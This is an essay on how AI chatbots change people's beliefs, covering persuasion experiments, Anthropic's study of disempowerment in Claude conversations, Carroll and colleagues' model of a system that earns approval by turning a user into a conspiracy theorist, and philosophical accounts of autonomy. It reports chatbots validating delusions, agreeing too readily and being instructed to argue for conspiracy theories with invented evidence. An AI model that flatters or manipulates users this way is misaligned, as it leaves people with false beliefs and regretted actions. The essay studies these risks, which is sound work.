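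The researchers also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking dialogues greatly improved these posts, while promoting dialogues had little effect on them, even though the two kinds of dialogue changed private belief by similar amounts.

Writing a post is closer to standing by a belief than rating it on a slider is, because people have to put the claim in their own words and imagine others reading it. People who had become more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory may not have been sure enough to recommend it to anyone. If so, the dialogue promoting the theory produced belief that people did not fully endorse, which would not be visible from belief ratings alone.

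But people can keep quiet about a sincere belief because they fear looking foolish. A participant whose belief in a conspiracy theory rose from 55 to 69 risks more embarrassment by posting about it than one whose belief fell from 55 to 43 and who now wants to warn others. The posts were also hypothetical. They show a difference in what people were willing to write that day, but the experiment did not test whether people would defend what they wrote later on.

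### Approval and regret in real conversations

Researchers choose the model's aim in experiments, but in ordinary use people bring their own questions and sometimes return to tell the chatbot how things turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, carried out the study with academic collaborators.

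The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. They say a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgments or actions less true to their own values. They could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential might involve Claude confirming a delusion, or a user relying on Claude for moral judgments or for decisions across much of their life.

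The researchers used Claude to analyse the transcripts instead of reading through them themselves. One version filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Claude then summarised groups of similar cases without revealing individual users' conversations. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-step scale. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

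In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments at 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Milder cases of each type were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

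Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations that showed signs of actual harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and had taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018% (about 270).

These two groups responded very differently. Many of those who had acted had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message written by Claude. They often regretted it, sometimes at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief, such as an elaborate theory about surveillance, still held it. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some had also ended relationships or confronted people because of their new belief.

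Users' ratings showed a similar pattern. The researchers examined more than 500,000 other interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had made a value judgment or taken an action at odds with their values, but above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

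The method creates part of this contrast. Regret is one of the main signs the classifier uses to identify an action that went against someone's values, so people in that group are bound to look dissatisfied, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The signs of an adopted belief include remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which suggest that the user is pleased. The high ratings therefore can't show how most people feel after a chatbot has misled them, but they do show that some people strongly approve of conversations that, by the classifier's assessment, left them with false beliefs.

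The feedback also comes from people who chose to give it, and Anthropic notes that they may rate mainly conversations that were unusually good or bad. A thumbs up applies to the whole conversation, so it could mean that the user liked Claude's tone, agreed with its conclusion or got help with something else.

These users also differ from participants in persuasion experiments in that Claude was usually not trying to win them over to a view of its own. It most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what people already suspected, and users often came back for more confirmation. Anthropic emphasises that people actively sought these answers. Their satisfaction is therefore more like that of participants who discussed a theory they found partly credible with a model promoting it than that of believers who were argued out of a theory.

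Ratings also matter because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Companies often train a preference model, a system that predicts which of several answers people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and found that picking the ones the preference model scored highest made little difference to how common disempowering answers were. So this preference model didn't discourage such answers, but it didn't strongly favor them either, although the raw ratings might have raised that fear. If a company trained a chatbot to win approval, approval would become weaker evidence that the chatbot's influence was good.

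### Why conversation logs miss regret

Sharma and colleagues could recognise regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and they did not link a person's separate conversations. They would miss someone who sent a message on Monday and complained about it in a new chat on Friday, or someone who told only a friend or simply stopped using Claude. The researchers therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably underestimates.

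Conversation logs could greatly undercount regret. Suppose 1,000 people act on bad advice from a chatbot, 400 of them later regret it, and one in ten of those 400 says so in the original conversation. The logs would contain 40 expressions of regret, and an analyst who assumed everyone else was content would estimate the regret rate at 4% instead of 40%.

How quickly people discover a mistake also affects what the logs contain. Someone who sends their girlfriend a cold message may get an angry reply within minutes, while the conversation with Claude is still open. Someone who comes to believe that their colleagues are spying on them may take months to doubt it, if they ever do. By then they have little reason to return to the conversation, and may be embarrassed to. Regret about actions would therefore appear in the logs more often than regret about beliefs, even if people eventually regretted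 both equally.

People who never notice the mistake are harder to count. They sincerely think the chatbot helped them, so waiting longer or linking their conversations would not reveal any regret. Someone whom a chatbot has correctly talked out of a conspiracy theory may feel the same way and give the same thumbs up. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know whether the belief is true and how the person would react to learning what the chatbot did. The logs show, at most, whether the belief is true.

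## What later approval of a changed belief can show

Researchers could fill the gaps in conversation logs by contacting people months later and asking what they think of the change in their beliefs. If nearly everyone was glad of the change, many readers would conclude that these people had made up their own minds. A well-known idea in philosophy and another in public policy support that conclusion, but both work better for desires and choices than for beliefs.

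### The case for letting people judge for themselves

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, care which of their desires move them to act. An unwilling drug addict hates his craving and wants it to have no power over him, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. A willing addict is delighted with his craving and would take the drug whatever he thought about it, yet Frankfurt held that he takes it "freely and of his own free will" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt (2005) described the underlying ability as detaching ourselves from what is going on in our minds, observing it, and approving or disapproving.

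If this account also covers beliefs, the man who gave up his moon-landing theory owns his new belief as long as he reflects on it and approves of it. He might own it even if the change was shaping and would have happened however good or bad the reasons were, just as the willing addict would have taken the drug anyway. Philosophers who think the history of an attitude matters reject this conclusion.

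The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard for public policy in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as a reminder or a default. Thaler and Sunstein held that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives some easy cases, including two men who wanted the result beforehand and welcome it afterwards. Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his pills, is very glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wished he could stop smoking, and the pictures of sick people on cigarette packets got him to quit.

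The standard is attractive because it respects people's own judgments. People may also be uniquely well placed to know whether a choice has made them better off, as Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves*. And nobody else has to act as judge, which matters a great deal for beliefs because few people would trust a government or AI company to decide which changes of mind are improvements.

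The standard of later approval is also stricter than a satisfaction survey. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets it as a hypothetical test. A nudge passes if the person would agree to it afterwards, given plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. He adds that the person must be glad to have been nudged, not only glad of their choice, since someone who wants to make their own mistakes could like the choice and resent the nudge. Similarly, a person could endorse a changed belief but not the process that changed it.

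### Why approving of a belief is nearly automatic

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants something and disapproves of wanting it, but people rarely disapprove of their own beliefs in this way. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. Richard Moran built on this observation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). You normally find out what you believe by considering the facts, so you have no separate way to examine the belief and judge it.

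If a researcher asks the man whether the moon landings happened, he thinks about the flag, the rod that held it out and the thousands of people who would have had to keep quiet. If the researcher asks whether his belief in the landings is correct, he thinks about the same things and gives the same answer. He will also say that his old belief was a mistake, because it contradicts the new one. All three answers express the same belief, so they count as only one piece of evidence.

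The same is true of degrees of belief. A man who once believed the hoax theory and now rates it at 20 out of 100 has already estimated the chance that he used to be right. If asked for that chance directly, he should give the same number unless he answers carelessly.

A hypothetical example shows how little later approval of a changed belief can reveal about what caused the change. Suppose half of all lasting changes come from reflection and half from shaping by someone else, and 97% of people who reflected say their new belief is correct, compared with 95% of those whose beliefs someone else shaped. Learning that a person approves would raise the probability that they reflected from 50% to about 50.5%.

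Approval is not fully automatic. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) quotes G. E. Moore, who said that he could not tell what is true apart from what he thinks is true, but that he still understood the supposition "that what I think true may nevertheless be false". The man can therefore worry that he changed his mind because he was tired and the chatbot was slick. But if he takes the worry seriously, he will probably become less sure that the landings were real, and his rating will already reflect that. He might also regret changing his mind, perhaps because he lost friends who still believe in the hoax. That regret would be about the consequences of the new belief and would not show whether he reached it by weighing reasons.

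Approval of the process that changed a belief is more informative than approval of the belief itself, because people can withhold it without contradicting themselves. A man who now thinks the moon landings were real can still object that the researchers told the model to persuade him, or that it would have argued for a hoax just as readily. Suppose half of the people whose beliefs changed had reflected and the other half had been shaped by somebody else. If, after learning how the change came about, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second approved of the process, a person's approval would raise the chance that they had reflected from 50% to 67%. Nobody has measured these percentages, but a gap of this kind is plausible.

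People judge a process partly by its results. Someone who has come to believe a conclusion tends to think that the claims supporting it were true and that whoever made them was honest. This may partly explain why people gave good ratings to a model that had argued for conspiracy theories. Approval of the process therefore adds the most evidence when people have learned things about it that they could not have inferred from their new belief, such as the model's instructions.

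### When the influence also produces the approval

Sunstein acknowledges that a nudge can change the preferences by which people later judge it. In one of his examples, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings make him stop, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do something so dangerous. Mary, unlike Jonathan, has no clear preference beforehand. She is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover, likes it and has no wish to switch. If she had been enrolled in an expensive plan with generous cover instead, she would have liked that one just as much. Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about having an operation, follows his doctor's advice whether it is for or against.

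Mary and Thomas would approve of either outcome, so their approval can't show which was better for them. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments who were unsure about a conspiracy theory were in a similar position, since dialogues promoting the theory and dialogues debunking it moved them about equally far in opposite directions. If people nearly always approve of the belief they end up with, most of these participants would have approved of whichever belief the dialogue led them to.

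Sunstein responds that the standard still rules some things out. In one example, Gretchen's employer redesigns the cafeteria so that she sees the salads first. She starts eating salad and enjoys it, but if she had disliked it, the redesign would have failed the standard. So disapproval can be strong evidence that something went wrong even where approval is weak evidence that it went right. This constrains influencers, but the most effective ones would meet the standard most easily. Sunstein concedes that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

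He suggests that in the hard cases planners may have to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when nobody steers them. The equivalent for a belief is to check whether it is true and what the evidence supports. This is sensible, but it requires an outside judge, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

Pettigrew's hypothetical version also needs an outside judge, because someone must decide which ways of thinking are irrational before imagining the person without them. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden raises a related objection. He argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their phrase. According to Sunstein's summary of this view, one interpretation covers only people like Ted, who admit to a self-control problem, while the other relies on preferences that planners attribute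 to people who have never expressed them.

Frankfurt's account has a similar weakness. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why desires about desires should have any special claim to be a person's own. An influence that can give someone a desire can presumably also make them approve of it. Looking for approval of that approval repeats the problem, and Watson thought it arbitrary to stop the series by calling one step a decisive commitment. Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his idea of a decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

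### AI systems that gain by changing the judge

Training a system to win approval makes the problem worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose standards change over time and who scores each of an AI system's actions by the standards they hold at that moment.

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, the system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob doesn't want such content at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100, for a total of 800 over ten steps. They calculate that if there are more than two steps, the system gets the highest total by always showing Bob the content. Nobody has to intend this result, which follows from adding up approval over time without considering where it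 comes from.

They argue that many recommender systems already optimise something close to this total, because the systems learn from clicks people make after the system has begun to influence them. However, Bob's scores are assumed, so the example does not show that any existing chatbot converts its users. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not strongly favour harmful influence.

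Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob is injured and the system offers him painful exercises, which he dreads at first and later values. The scores could be identical, but most people would call this help. So even a complete record of what Bob approved of, and when, would not be enough to tell whether the system had helped or manipulated him.

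### Asking before the influence begins

One remedy is to use the standards people hold before the influence begins, but this can entrench the views they start with. It protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy content, because the best policy is then to leave him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies forever, a problem Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". This matters especially for debunking dialogues with people who already believe the theory, since by their initial standards they should keep believing it.

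People's disapproval of a belief change beforehand is also as automatic as their approval afterward. A man who believes the moon landings were faked thinks that anyone who talks him out of it will have led him into error. If researchers ask him in advance whether he wants to end up believing in the landings, he will say no. Once he has changed his mind, he will say he is glad, because both times he is judging the change by what he believes when asked.

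Pettigrew considers requiring approval both before and after the change, and tests this requirement on choices that change what people value. His numbers below measure how much a person values each life.

| Case | When the person judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
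| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a government nudges each of these people to adopt a child. The happy parent is glad afterwards but would have objected beforehand, so a rule requiring approval both before and after blocks the nudge. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so the rule allows the nudge, even though it takes them from a life they valued at 120 to one they value at only 12.

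Pettigrew therefore proposes that people should combine the values of their earlier and later selves. If someone gives the earlier self three quarters of the weight, the unhappy parent's score is 99 for parenthood and 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails. But the happy parent's score is 38 for parenthood and 12 for staying child-free, so that nudge passes, although Pettigrew had introduced it as one that seemed illegitimate. The later self is so enthusiastic about parenthood that it would score higher even if that self had just over 3% of the weight. An influencer who can produce enough enthusiasm can therefore still pass this test.

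Pettigrew averages only values. He thinks people should make decisions with the beliefs they have now, so his method does not settle whether to trust a belief that a future conversation will produce.

### The reflection principle

Philosophers have a separate principle for that question. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed what he called Reflection, which has nothing to do with reflection as a way of changing one's mind. It uses credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If $Cr_0$ is a person's credence now and $Cr_1$ is their credence at some later time, the principle is:

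$$Cr_0(p \mid Cr_1(p) = x) = x$$

Supposing that you will later believe $p$ to degree $x$, you should believe it to degree $x$ now. If you are certain that by tomorrow evening you will be 80% confident that a bridge is unsafe, you should be 80% confident now. If you don't know what you will think, your present credence should be the average of your possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities. This is reasonable when you will later know everything you know now and more.

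Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you will become 80% sure of a claim, but that the claim would still have only a 50% chance of being true if you did. You should be willing to agree now to sell a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true for 50p if you become 80% sure, and then to buy it back for 80p once you are. You would lose 30p whether or not the claim was true. By adding a side bet on whether you will become 80% sure, a bookmaker can make you lose 15p in every case. Briggs answers that this loss reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence, because you suspect that your future self will misjudge the claim, and the bookmaker profits from the disagreement between your present and future selves.

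Sometimes this suspicion is correct. In an example by David Christensen, you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that you should already be 99% sure you can fly, which is absurd. Van Fraassen (1995) said that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair him. According to Spohn (2023), philosophers now know that the principle holds only under restrictions.

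Briggs states two conditions under which it does hold. You must be certain that you will respond rationally to what you learn, and certain that what you learn will be true. People rarely meet these conditions perfectly, so she adds a correction:

$$Cr_0(p \mid Cr_1(p) = x) = x - D_x$$

Here $D_x$ is the amount by which you expect a later credence of $x$ to exceed what true evidence, rationally assessed, would support.

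In one of her examples, taken from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a coin landed. That leaves a 5% chance that he guesses correctly and a 5% chance that he guesses wrongly. He is so eloquent that if he says heads, you will become certain of heads. You should therefore treat your future certainty as grounds for only 95% confidence, a discount of 0.05.

The same method works for a dialogue with a chatbot. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that a company hid a chemical leak. She will discuss it with a chatbot tomorrow, and she knows she will end up either 90% or 10% sure that it did. How much she should trust a later credence of 90% depends on what she thinks of the chatbot now.

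| What Maria thinks now | What a later 90% is worth to her now |
|---|---|
| The chatbot will present true evidence fairly, and she will assess it well | 90% |
| The operator will choose a side by tossing a coin, and the chatbot will persuade her of it | 50% |
| There is a 75% chance that it is fair and a 25% chance of the coin toss | 80% |
| There is a 75% chance that it is fair and a 25% chance that it always argues that the company hid the leak | 74% |

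The last figure comes from imagining 800 such conversations. The chatbot is fair in 600 of them, and 300 of these leave her 90% sure. She is right in 270 of those 300. In the other 200 conversations, the chatbot always argues that the company hid the leak, and she always ends up 90% sure but is right in only 100. The claim is therefore true in 370 of the 500 conversations that leave her 90% sure, or 74%. If she ends up at 10% instead, she can trust that figure completely, because only a fair chatbot would have led her there.

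Maria's advance judgment is more useful than the hoax believer's objection to ending up with a particular belief, because she is judging the method before it has affected her and hasn't ruled out either conclusion. After the conversation, she could still lower her 90% to 74% if she remembers her reasons for doubt. But if the chatbot has also persuaded her that it is fair, she will see no need to lower it.

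### Why the earlier self has no special authority

But the earlier self may be wrong about the method too. If Maria had thought there was a 90% chance of a coin toss and a 10% chance that the chatbot was fair, she would have treated later confidence of 90% as grounds for only 54%. She would have given the conversation almost no weight, even if the chatbot was completely fair. Many conspiracy believers distrust official sources in a similar way, and their distrust may come from somebody who misled them years ago.

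Ordinary learning also overturns earlier judgments, including judgments about what counts as good evidence. A student who takes a statistics course may discover that the anecdotes she used to rely on prove very little. Nobody thinks she needs her earlier self's permission to stop relying on them. Christensen goes further and compares a person's beliefs at different times to the beliefs of two different people, which don't have to agree. Briggs thinks this is too permissive, because people could not plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later beliefs were no more connected than those of strangers. The connection she requires still allows any change that the person's current standards would support, given new evidence.

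Changes in the standards themselves are harder to assess. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of studying at a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave believing in God. If the university would ruin the student's judgment, the later belief deserves no trust. If it would teach the student to notice a kind of evidence they used to miss, they should trust the belief even before enrolling. It might also do some of each. The student has to find out whether the professors teach people to recognise real evidence, and neither suspicion beforehand nor gratitude afterwards can show that.

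## Whether the way a belief was produced decides the question

If later approval can't show whether people changed their own minds, the history of the change might. Philosophers of free will disagree about whether history matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* uses the term "internalist" for theories on which only a person's present psychology matters. On externalist theories, its causal history matters too. McKenna, who argues that a theory can still do without history, counts both Frankfurt and Watson among the philosophers who leave it out.

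The accounts are easiest to compare on the same cases, all invented here.

- **The rod.** The man who thinks NASA staged the moon landings talks with a chatbot instructed to change his mind. It gives him accurate facts, including the rod that held out the flag, and leaves out nothing that would seriously help his side. He drops the theory.
- **The memo.** A woman who is unsure about the landings talks with a chatbot instructed to convince her of the hoax. It invents a memo in which a NASA engineer describes the film set, and she comes to believe the theory.
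- **The tram.** A voter is unsure whether a new tram line would reduce traffic in her town. The company that hopes to build it has instructed a chatbot to argue that it would. Everything the chatbot tells her is true, but it leaves out two studies of similar towns where traffic did not fall. She ends up convinced.

Somebody fixed the aim beforehand in all three conversations, so that can't distinguish them. The tram conversation differs from the rod conversation because the missing evidence might have changed her conclusion.

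### Influence that gets past a person's judgment

Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that how a person came to hold a value matters, using the example of two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she loves philosophy, and she developed this devotion herself. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has experts study Ann's values and secretly brainwash Beth into sharing them. Beth is now as devoted as Ann and approves of her devotion when she thinks about it.

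An account based on approval has to treat the two women alike. Mele thinks that Ann governs herself and Beth does not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess what she values. Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that most philosophers on both sides of the free will debate have the intuition that manipulated people are unfree. Some think this is because manipulated people lack ultimate control over what they do, while others think it is because manipulation damages their psychological capacities. The first explanation is little help with chatbots, since nobody has ultimate control over what a chatbot, a newspaper or a teacher tells them.

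None of the three conversations bypassed the person's judgment as Beth's brainwashing did. The man thought about the rod, and the woman thought about the memo. Bypassed judgment therefore can't make the woman's belief less her own than the man's is his, but Mele's conditions for self-government also require that people's beliefs allow informed deliberation. The woman fails this condition because the chatbot gave her forged material, even though her judgment may have worked perfectly well. The voter is harder to place because everything she learned was true, but she still lacks information she would have wanted.

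In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and control*, Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and is "moderately reasons-responsive". Roughly, this means the process lets them recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and could lead them to act differently if there were a good enough reason. People make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for the actions it produces. Beth never had the chance to do this with the values her dean gave her.

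The theory covers actions, omissions, consequences and emotions. Extending it to belief seems natural, but the result depends on what we count as part of the process that produced the belief. If the process is just the woman's own reasoning, it responds to reasons well enough, since a memo full of obvious mistakes would have impressed her less. If it also includes the chatbot, it hardly responds to reasons at all, because the chatbot would have invented something whether or not the landings were real. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for deciding which process is relevant. We can often rely on intuition for actions, but here the whole verdict depends on which process we choose.

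The wider process is better for telling reflection from shaping, because the woman can't rule out shaping by reasoning carefully about whatever reaches her. The narrower process still matters to whether we should blame her for believing in the hoax, since she may have been perfectly reasonable and still have been shaped.

### What people would think if they knew the history

John Christman's test lets people judge their own history. He dropped the usual requirement that autonomous people identify with their attitudes and required only that they not be alienated from them, a change that Quante criticises in *Autonomous by Default* (2013). People are alienated from an attitude if they would feel and judge that it was foreign and had to be rejected if they reflected on how it had developed. The reflection itself must be undistorted, so Beth's approval does not count if the brainwashing also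 affected how she reflects.

Requiring that people not feel alienated from a belief is weaker than requiring that they approve of it, and more realistic. Few people have ever endorsed their belief that Paris is in France, but they would not feel alienated from it if they remembered learning it at school. Christman also has a political reason for caring about the capacity to reflect. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* discusses a tradition in which a government is legitimate only if citizens who can critically appraise their own convictions could support it.

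The test gives plausible results for the rod and the memo. Most people in the man's position would probably accept that the facts had convinced them, even after reading the chatbot's instructions, while the woman would be appalled. But two voters could have the same conversation about the tram, learn the same things about it and react differently. One might feel used, while the other might shrug and say that companies always argue for their own projects. It seems right for the answer to depend on the person when a personal value is at stake, but less so for a belief about traffic, since the missing studies are equally relevant to that belief for both voters.

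People can also feel alienated from a craving and go on having it, but beliefs rarely work like this. Once the woman learns that the chatbot invented the memo behind her belief in the hoax, she would normally drop the belief rather than keep it and feel alienated from it. This brings Christman's test close to one that the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed for the beliefs of a group in *Truth and truthfulness* (2002). Williams asked whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had acquired it.

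Williams's test comes from critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that began with the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and social scientists. Raymond Geuss reconstructed their method in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). He wrote that critical theories aim at "making agents aware of hidden coercion", and so freeing them from it (quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013)). *Theories of Ideology* explains that Geuss distinguished three ways to criticise a set of beliefs. One can argue that people formed them by a defective process, that they support injustice, or, as in Williams's test, that anyone who understood their origin would have conclusive reasons to reject them.

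The obvious objection to judging a belief by its origin is that doing so commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of ignoring the belief's merits. *Ideal Speech*, a London Review of Books review of Geuss's book, calls criticism by origin "opaque". Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, tried to connect origin and merit by defining a sound belief as one that people could have accepted in a discussion free of illegitimate power. Williams doubted that anyone could specify illegitimate power in advance, because a good argument is a form of power over the person who hears it. He therefore started from the beliefs that people actually have and imagined them questioning those beliefs step by step.

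In Williams's example, a disadvantaged group believes that its society is just. Its members notice that they believe this only because their instructors, who belong to the ruling group, taught it to them. They then see that the instructors' authority depends on the society being just, and that the instructors would have taught the same thing even if it were not. The teaching now gives them no reason to believe that the society is just, and it begins to look like a method of control. Williams contrasts this with learning mathematics or geography, where teachers have no obvious reason to teach something unless it is probably true, and where the lessons suggest other ways to find out whether it is.

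The same questions can be asked about the chatbot. The operator's instructions fully explain why it argued as it did in all three conversations. So the fact that it argued for a conclusion is no reason to accept it, and each person has to rely on what they can learn in some other way. The man can look up the rod and will find it. The woman will find no trace of the memo. The voter will find that the claims about trams are true, and if she looks a little further, she will also find the two missing studies. Whether she then gives up her belief depends on how good the studies are.

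Williams had to assume that his critics could establish that power had caused the belief, which is difficult for a whole society. Showing that the belief benefits the powerful isn't enough, as Jon Elster argues in an essay reprinted in *Ideology* (Eagleton, 1994). Oppressed people often fail to see that their situation is unjust, and this suits their rulers, but the benefit does not explain the failure unless some mechanism connects the two. Persuasion experiments avoid much of this difficulty because random assignment shows that the dialogue caused the average change, and the researchers have the instructions and the transcripts.

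A harder problem is deciding what "properly understood" means. Williams saw that if people judge how they came to hold a belief by all their current beliefs, nearly any belief will pass, because their current beliefs include that belief and whatever supports it. If they use somebody else's standards, the test adds nothing to that other person's opinion of the belief. He proposed that people should start from their current beliefs and revise them as they go, and he noted that an outside influence often prompts this.

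But whoever supplies the outside influence has power too. Someone could falsely tell the man that NASA paid for the chatbot, and he might give up a true belief for what seemed to him an excellent reason. The corrective conversations after promoting dialogues had a similar weakness, because the explanation came with a second AI's counterarguments. So an account of how a belief arose needs checking as much as the belief does. Geuss thought that a critical theory must itself be capable of being true or false, and a record of the conversation at least makes it possible to check such an account, though it helps less with what the chatbot left out.

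### When a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about his own convictions. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) recounts one of his examples. Philosophers trained at Oxford tend to accept a distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic truths, such as "it is raining", while those trained at Harvard tend to reject it. Cohen trained at Oxford and accepted the distinction, but he knew he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. He also worried about his Marxist upbringing and about people's religious beliefs. He set out an argument that keeping such a belief is irrational unless you have good reason to think your grounds are better than those of people with the rival upbringing.

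In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot calls the argument fallacious. A reviewer in New Left Review finds the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would call their own belief irrational just because a case they have never heard might be equally strong. That seems right, because almost any belief has some unheard case against it, but Cohen also knew that intelligent people had heard a case for the other side and accepted it. If he thought that their reasons were as good as his, and that he preferred his own only because he knew them better, he should have become less confident, as *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* argues. If he had looked at both sides and found the Harvard arguments worse, the accident of his education would be no reason to change his mind.

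Costello and colleagues' experiments with uncertain people are a real version of Cohen's thought experiment, because the same model led some participants to believe a conspiracy theory and led similar participants away from it. None of them could say that they had chosen their teacher for good reasons, as Cohen perhaps could about Oxford.

How much this should worry a participant depends on whether the conversation would have convinced them in any case. A ratio makes this more exact:

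$$\frac{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{the claim is true})}{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{the claim is false})}$$

If a conversation would convince 70% of people whether or not the claim is true, becoming convinced is no evidence for the claim, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance beforehand should go back to 50%. If the conversation would convince 70% when the claim is true and 35% when it is false, people are twice as likely to be convinced when it is true, and the same person should end at about 67%. Learning that a conversation would be equally convincing either way removes the support it seemed to provide, but does not show that the claim is false.

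This calculation assumes that people know only that the arguments convinced them. The man knows more, because he can see why a rod would hold out a flag and can check that the rod existed. When a model was about equally persuasive on either side, participants who could not check its claims had little reason to trust the resulting belief.

Another view is that a factual belief should be judged by whether it is true and whether the person has good evidence for it, not by how it was produced. Nobody objects that they did not autonomously choose to believe that a bridge is closed. On this view, the rod conversation went well because it left the man with a true belief and real evidence, and the memo conversation went badly because it did the opposite. The tram case can't be judged until we know what the full evidence supports.

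There is a lot to be said for judging a belief change by whether the new belief is true rather than by how it was produced. For the sake of a friend's health, most of us would rather they were pushed into the truth about a vaccine than gently misled about it by a process they would approve of. This view also explains why people worry more about chatbots that promote conspiracy theories than about chatbots that debunk them, although both use much the same techniques.

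But someone can have good evidence for a belief and hold it for another reason. Elster describes a man who longs for a promotion and believes that he will get it. He has very good grounds for this belief, but he reached it through wishful thinking. The belief may be true, but he would presumably have held it without those grounds, so he may be the last to notice if his boss later becomes unfriendly. Likewise, if someone implanted a true belief in him while he slept, it would serve him well until the evidence changed.

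So truth matters more than autonomy in judging whether a conversation did someone good on a factual question, but we can't tell from the truth of a belief whether the person reached it by reflection. Judging influence only by its results also requires somebody to decide what is true before the conversation starts. That is easy with the moon landings, but in the tram example the company would willingly decide, and it has a stake in the answer.

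### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the AI influences people. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They focus on these mechanisms to help developers reduce the harm, and they accept that AI persuasion can also do good.

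By this standard, the rod case is rational persuasion and the memo case is manipulation. The tram case is again in between. The chatbot relied on relevant facts, but selected facts can misrepresent the evidence as a whole, and the voter could not tell that they had been selected. A long list of accurate claims can cause a similar problem, because it may both supply evidence and exploit a mental shortcut.

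The paper also cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), who characterise AI manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Real debunking dialogues are more covert than the rod case suggests. *Just the Facts* called the AI neutral while instructing it to persuade, which was a form of concealment. The concealment probably contributed little to the effect, but someone could reasonably object to it even if it changed nothing.

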